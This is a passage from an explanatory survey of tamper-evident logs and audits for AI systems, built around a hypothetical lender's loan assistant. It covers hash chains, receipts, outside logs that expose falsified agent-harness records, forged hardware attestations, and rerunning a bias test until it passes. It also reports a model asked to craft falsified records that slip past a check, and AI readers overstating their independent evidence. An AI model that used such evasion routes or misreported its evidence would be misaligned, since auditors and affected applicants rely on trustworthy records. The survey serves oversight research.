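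After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the program rejected the same five receipts, and all 13 test cases gave the expected result. Thousands of random changes to signed receipts would not have exposed the fault, because each would have broken the signature, so the tester had to be able to sign receipts.

Zhou found another fault that checking the receipt can't fix. For one of the two coding agents it supports, CATP joins the parts of a command with spaces before hashing them. A command to delete one file called "old data" and a command to delete two files called "old" and "data" therefore have the same hash. The message that the EigenLabs service signs has the same weakness. Zhou didn't show that anyone could exploit the fault in practice.

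In a third test, Zhou cut a 600-entry log to 550 entries and then to 350, and the local check passed both shortened logs. Someone holding a checkpoint made at entry 400 could detect only the second cut.

No test suite includes a record-keeper that puts the same false information in its log and its receipts, such as a wrong model hash that the lender's program writes from the start. Of the systems here, only *VRMaaS* would be likely to expose the wrong hash, because its proof covers the model's computation. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a receipt design for evaluations of AI agents, states that no receipt system can detect reference data that is false but consistent, or transactions that never reach the party recording them.

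### What the protection costs

The times below come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so small differences are not meaningful. But the range is so wide that the type of protection must explain most of it.

| System | What it does for each record | Time to make | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | adds it to a hash chain | 22 microseconds | 12 microseconds |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | adds it to a chain and a tree, with an anchor every 100 events | 48 microseconds (median) | – |
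| Liu and Yu | gets signatures from two companies, on servers in separate data centres | 3.7 milliseconds | 5.0 milliseconds |
| Zhou | saves it to disk before the agent may act, and later signs a receipt | 85 milliseconds, without the receipt | 174 milliseconds |
| *VRMaaS* | proves the model's computation | 50 to 206 seconds | 1.9 to 5.1 seconds |

Hashing and signing take almost no time compared with running a model. In a live test that included a language model, Liu and Yu measured an average of 813 milliseconds per task with both companies signing and 771 milliseconds with no records at all. The simpler linked list took 826 milliseconds even though it involves less work, so with 30 tasks per design the differences are partly noise. Proving the computation takes much longer. At the longest time in the table, proving 60 scores one after another would take almost three and a half hours,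 which may be acceptable for an audit but not for a customer waiting for an answer.

The defences also need little storage, except for proofs. The Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. The records signed by two companies take about 2,100 bytes per task, and a *VRMaaS* proof package takes 29 to 56 kilobytes. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user and the provider both sign the state of the user's chatbot conversations. It adds roughly 190 bytes, or 0.9%, to 21 kilobytes of text.

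Anchoring costs money as well as time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 deposits on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 events with one deposit per 100 events would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A deposit every ten events would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95 and leave at most ten events open to rewriting at any time. At these prices, a separate deposit for each of the lender's 60 records would cost about $413 on the main chain or 14 cents on the cheaper one.

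## What can an operator still do when every signature checks out?

If the lender spends the 14 cents to deposit a hash of each of its 60 records on an outside blockchain as soon as its software writes the record, it can no longer reseal record 41 unnoticed. But in June it could still leave the refusal out of the log and let the next customer's answer take position 41. It could also write a false record and deposit the hash of that. And because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the lender could submit the application to the assistant repeatedly and log only the answer it likes. In each case the hashes match, the signatures verify, and the blockchain confirms the dates.

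### Events that never got a record

An omission is harder to detect than a deletion. If the lender deletes record 41 after record 42 exists, the chain has a visible gap. But if the lender's software never writes the record, the positions run from 1 to 59 without a break and each record contains the correct hash of the one before.

Rules about the log's own contents can't reveal events that were never logged. Kamimura's draft on refusal records includes a "Completeness Invariant", which requires every logged attempt to have exactly one outcome: a denial, a generated answer or an error. This exposes a lender that logs an application and then hides the answer, but not one that logs neither.

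Zhao proves that no log format can escape this problem by itself. The proof concerns claims that every action of some kind met a policy, such as "a person reviewed every refusal in June". The auditor applies a rule that reads the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Zhao assumes that the operator may leave actions out but never invents any, and that independent parties, if there are any, record accurately. In the lender's case, two histories are possible:

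```
World 1:  5 refusals in June, a person reviewed all 5
          the log has 5 refusals
World 2:  6 refusals in June, a person reviewed 5
          the log has the same 5 refusals
```

The log and its signatures are identical in both worlds, so the rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, which leaves "undecidable". The same argument works for any log, because there could always be a violation that the operator didn't record. An auditor who reads only the operator's records can therefore never soundly conclude that such a claim is true. Deposits with outsiders don't change this, because they contain hashes only of the entries that the operator submitted.

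Assuming that operators never invent actions makes the auditor's task easier than it really is. Without that assumption, the auditor has more possible worlds to rule out and still cannot conclude that a claim is "supported". The assumption matters more for a second result, that a single violation can contradict a claim. If the records show an action that needed approval, and a complete, independent log of approvals has none for it, the claim is false unless the operator invented the action, and few operators would incriminate themselves that way.

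### When someone else saw the event

Zhao's proof assumes that a violation could happen without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Whether this holds depends on what else the action affects.

In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm's AI agent emails documents, and all external email must pass through a gateway that another team runs. The agent's log is signed and chained and verifies correctly. It lists three external emails with attachments in March, but the gateway's log lists four. The auditor discovers the omission because the unlogged email still appears in an independent record.

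The auditor still can't say who sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message. The premise would also hold again if the agent could bypass the gateway and the claim covered what it sent that way. Before testing the firm's claim, Zhao therefore narrows it from "a person approves every external email" to a claim about emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of a named policy.

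Several independent records of the lender's activity may exist, but each has gaps. A model provider can count the requests it received, unless the lender runs the model itself. A delivery company can count letters, unless the lender shows its decisions on its own website. Figuera's Sello has a similar gap when an agent calls no participating service.

The applicants are harder to avoid, because each of them knows that they applied. If the lender had to give every applicant a ledger receipt on submission, applicants could check that their applications were in the ledger. If one in ten did so, independently of the others, a lender that left out 20 applications would have about a 12% chance of nobody noticing. Applicants would have to know to expect a receipt.

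*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an independent record of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A device on every link to the outside world stores hashes of the traffic, and a verifier can challenge any of them later. If an answer left the building without a log entry, the operator would have to explain its hash. The device must keep up with millions of packets per second, and the operator must not be able to hide much information in the permitted traffic, for example in its timing. The device also can't observe the computation inside the data centre.

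### What agent software writes down

AI agents usually have no second record by default. The program that runs an agent, called a *harness*, passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether someone who wasn't present can check such a log. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what it did.

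A study of the source code of 16 agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software. Three keep an append-only log, but the software writes it and, in one case, also computes its checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict, and a model from another company also found no framework that qualified. Two people re-judged a sample of the wider audit, but the sample didn't include this property, so the finding rests on the models. It also covers only software with public source code, which excludes Claude Code.

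Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and made the harness write false records during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, because nobody changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Another harness, SWE-agent, lost data without any interference. It accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends three together, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Everything in such a record may be true, with no sign that anything is missing. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

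### Whether a careful reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false record by reading it closely. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, then removed an item, changed one or added a false one in each of 115 records. They used an alteration only after checking that a strong model, shown the original and altered copies side by side, couldn't pick out the altered ones more often than chance. Three models and a panel of people then read the records one at a time.

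| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| people (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the alterations but also flagged two in five clean records. Claude was the most consistent but missed half the alterations. A clumsier forger would presumably be caught more often, although the size of the change made little difference to Claude's score.

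Omissions were even harder to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 faithful ones. Both did much better with the invented sentences, which Claude flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11.

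The same models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. But when asked which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, they overstated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor who gives a log to an AI reader may therefore get a correct diagnosis with an unjustified assurance that independent evidence supports it.

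### Comparing two logs

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log, which a separate program writes outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the program records both. It logs every request to the model and every reply, every process that starts and every file that changes. It chains the entries and gets a public service to timestamp the latest hash. The comparison works as follows:

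1. A short rule for each log format, 15 to 26 lines of code, splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool's output.
2. The first check looks for each unit of the outside log in the harness's record. A unit it can't find is an omission.
3. The reverse check looks for each unit of the harness's record in the outside log. A unit it can't find is an invention or a rewrite.
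4. A list of exemptions covers text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message it sends to the model.

In the lender's case, the first check would expose an answer with no record, and the reverse check would expose the milder text that replaced the refusal. Neither check requires a reader to judge whether the record looks plausible.

| Records tested | Alterations caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
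|---|---|---|
| 28 that aider wrote falsely | 28 of 28 | – |
| 115 on which the rules were developed | 98 of 115 | – |
| 115 new ones, five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| new ones from runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| two further harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The one false alarm in the third row makes the method look better than it is, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The fourth row is the best evidence, since they published every rule to their repository before the runs took place. The zero in that row covers only the reverse check. The omission check flagged 15 of the 84 records, and in each one SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls.

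A check that never flags anything would also raise no false alarms, so the reverse check was tested on 199 clean records compared with the outside log of the wrong run. It flagged all 199.

They also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the outside log, and asked it to add false statements that would pass. In 65 attempts with new text it never succeeded. In 35 others it repeated a genuine sentence from the same record, and all 35 passed, because the check tested only whether the outside log contained the sentence. A one-line change, which lets each logged sentence account for only one sentence in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter check also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness, while the original flagged none of them.

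The method needs a harness that can reach the model only through the logging program and can't write to the outside log. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the 84 runs by isolating each run's network connection, and no attempt to connect elsewhere succeeded. The method also needs an honest party to keep the outside log, which is a problem for the lender's auditor because the lender would normally run both programs and could rewrite both logs to match.

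A model provider's own records can fill this role. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in those runs. Each was identical to the entry in the outside log, and checking the records against these copies gave the same findings. An auditor of a lender that rents its model could ask the provider for such copies, if the provider keeps and agrees to share them. If the lender runs the model on its own machines, the second log only tests whether the lender's two accounts agree.

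The experiments were small, with programming tasks of at most seven minutes and a single operator. The outside log was also 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. A loan assistant that writes one letter per application would be simpler to monitor than a programming agent, but nobody has tested the method on one.

### Records that were false when written

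A second log exposes a false record only if its writer saw the facts before anyone falsified them. Dai and colleagues tested this with a harness in which a small program changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's own log. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result, and so would the provider's copy. But the outside program had also recorded the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

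A reader can learn little about content from an exit code. If the harness changed the wording of the last tool output and the model never saw that output again, the outside log would contain nothing to compare it with. The log also would not expose a false model hash that the lender's program signs at the start, or a false income that the lender typed into the application. Only the applicant's own copy can contradict the false income.

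Attested hardware is meant to help by letting an inspected program write the record, but it depends on a key inside the processor. In 2025 researchers disclosed several attacks in which someone with physical access to a server extracts such secrets by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, obtained a key from an Intel machine that still had fully trusted status, and also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI work with no protection. Whoever holds the Intel key can sign an attestation for any program, even one that never ran in protected hardware. A lender could use it to vouch for the program the auditor approved, insert its own public key, and then sign any answer under any model's hash. Intel wrote of two related attacks that they fall outside what its memory encryption protects against. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses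 Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a later attack that also allows forged attestations and has no simple software fix. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes certificates that identify the organisation in charge of each machine, so that a verifier can insist on a well-guarded data centre. That helps if the lender rents its servers from a cloud company that it can't bribe or enter, but not if the lender owns them.

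### Running many times and reporting the best

An operator can report results selectively without a missing key or a false entry. Suppose the auditor asks the lender to show that its assistant passes a test for bias. The assistant is biased, but because its answers vary, it has a 5% chance of passing by luck each time. If the lender runs the test 20 times, the assistant has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The lender then signs a passing run, with the correct model hash and a genuine timestamp, and discards the others.

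*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a protocol for proving facts about private software. A developer can run many audits under it and disclose only the favourable ones, so a valid certificate doesn't mean that no audit failed. *Attestable Audit* recommends that whoever relies on the certificate prescribe the audit's configuration. That prevents the developer from choosing an easier test, but the developer could still repeat the prescribed one until a run passed.

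Companies have done something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard had let a few companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would typically be about two standard deviations above their true score. Real variants differ in quality, so part of Meta's advantage would have come from picking a better model. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The paper recommends banning companies from withdrawing scores after submission and setting a public limit on private variants, for example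 three at a time.

A ban on withdrawal works only if someone else knows how many runs took place. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose K-Veritas for this purpose. Researchers put `kveritas run` in front of the command that starts an experiment. The software then watches the run from outside the experiment's own code:

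1. It hashes the source files before and after the run, captures everything the program prints, and extracts the reported results.
2. Every second, it samples the use of the processor, memory and graphics chip, so that a claim of long training without matching activity looks suspicious.
3. It combines all of this into one hash and sends only the hash to a signing service.
4. The service signs the hash with a key that the researcher never has.

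The service also registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted runs. The final report gives the number of runs that took place and the number the researcher kept. A lender that used K-Veritas for the bias test would have to show the auditor a report of 20 runs with one kept, so the auditor would know that the pass was selected from 20 runs.

Keita and Homan bound the chance that anyone produces a record that verifies but differs from the software's record of the run it watched. That chance is no more than the chance of breaking the signature scheme or the hash function. The bound doesn't cover runs that the software didn't watch. The lender could run the test 20 times without the prefix, note the random seed that gave the pass, and run it once more with the prefix and that seed. If the seed fixes the outcome, the report would correctly list one run and one kept.

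Keita and Homan acknowledge this gap and suggest that *pre-registration*, a public commitment to the plan before the experiment, would narrow it. Fixing the number of runs in the plan isn't enough if the lender can rehearse, so the auditor would do better to choose the seed or the test questions after the lender has committed to a model. Twenty extra runs could cost millions if each one trains a large model, but almost nothing if each is a short bias test.

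Someone who controls the computer's operating system can also feed the software false measurements, and anyone who stole the service's key could produce false reports about anything. Keita and Homan plan to add hardware attestation and to spread the signing over several independent services. They cite 43 records in a public registry as evidence of use, but none of these was an attempt to cheat the system. One covers a run of 1.8 seconds, and according to its report, the measurements were insufficient to judge whether real computation took place.

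An auditor who wants to sample the lender's ordinary records has to stop the lender from choosing the sample. Under the scheme in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), the lender would first commit to its whole set of records and register the commitment with several independent servers. A *randomness beacon*, a group of parties that together publish random values none of them can predict, would then determine which records to open. The servers mainly prevent the lender from backdating a commitment after the draw, or from registering several commitments under one name and showing only the best. The guarantees cover only the committed set, so a refusal without a record could not be drawn. Outside procedures would have to check that the set includes every application.

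K-Veritas can also log AI agents. Keita and Homan try to prevent omissions by making each designated action, such as a tool call or a file change, wait until its entry is in the log. This works only for agents that run with the recording software attached, and the lender could run another copy of its assistant without it. For approved loans, an outside bank that pays them out could close that gap by refusing any payment without a matching entry. A rejected application triggers no payment, so nobody downstream could ask for its entry.
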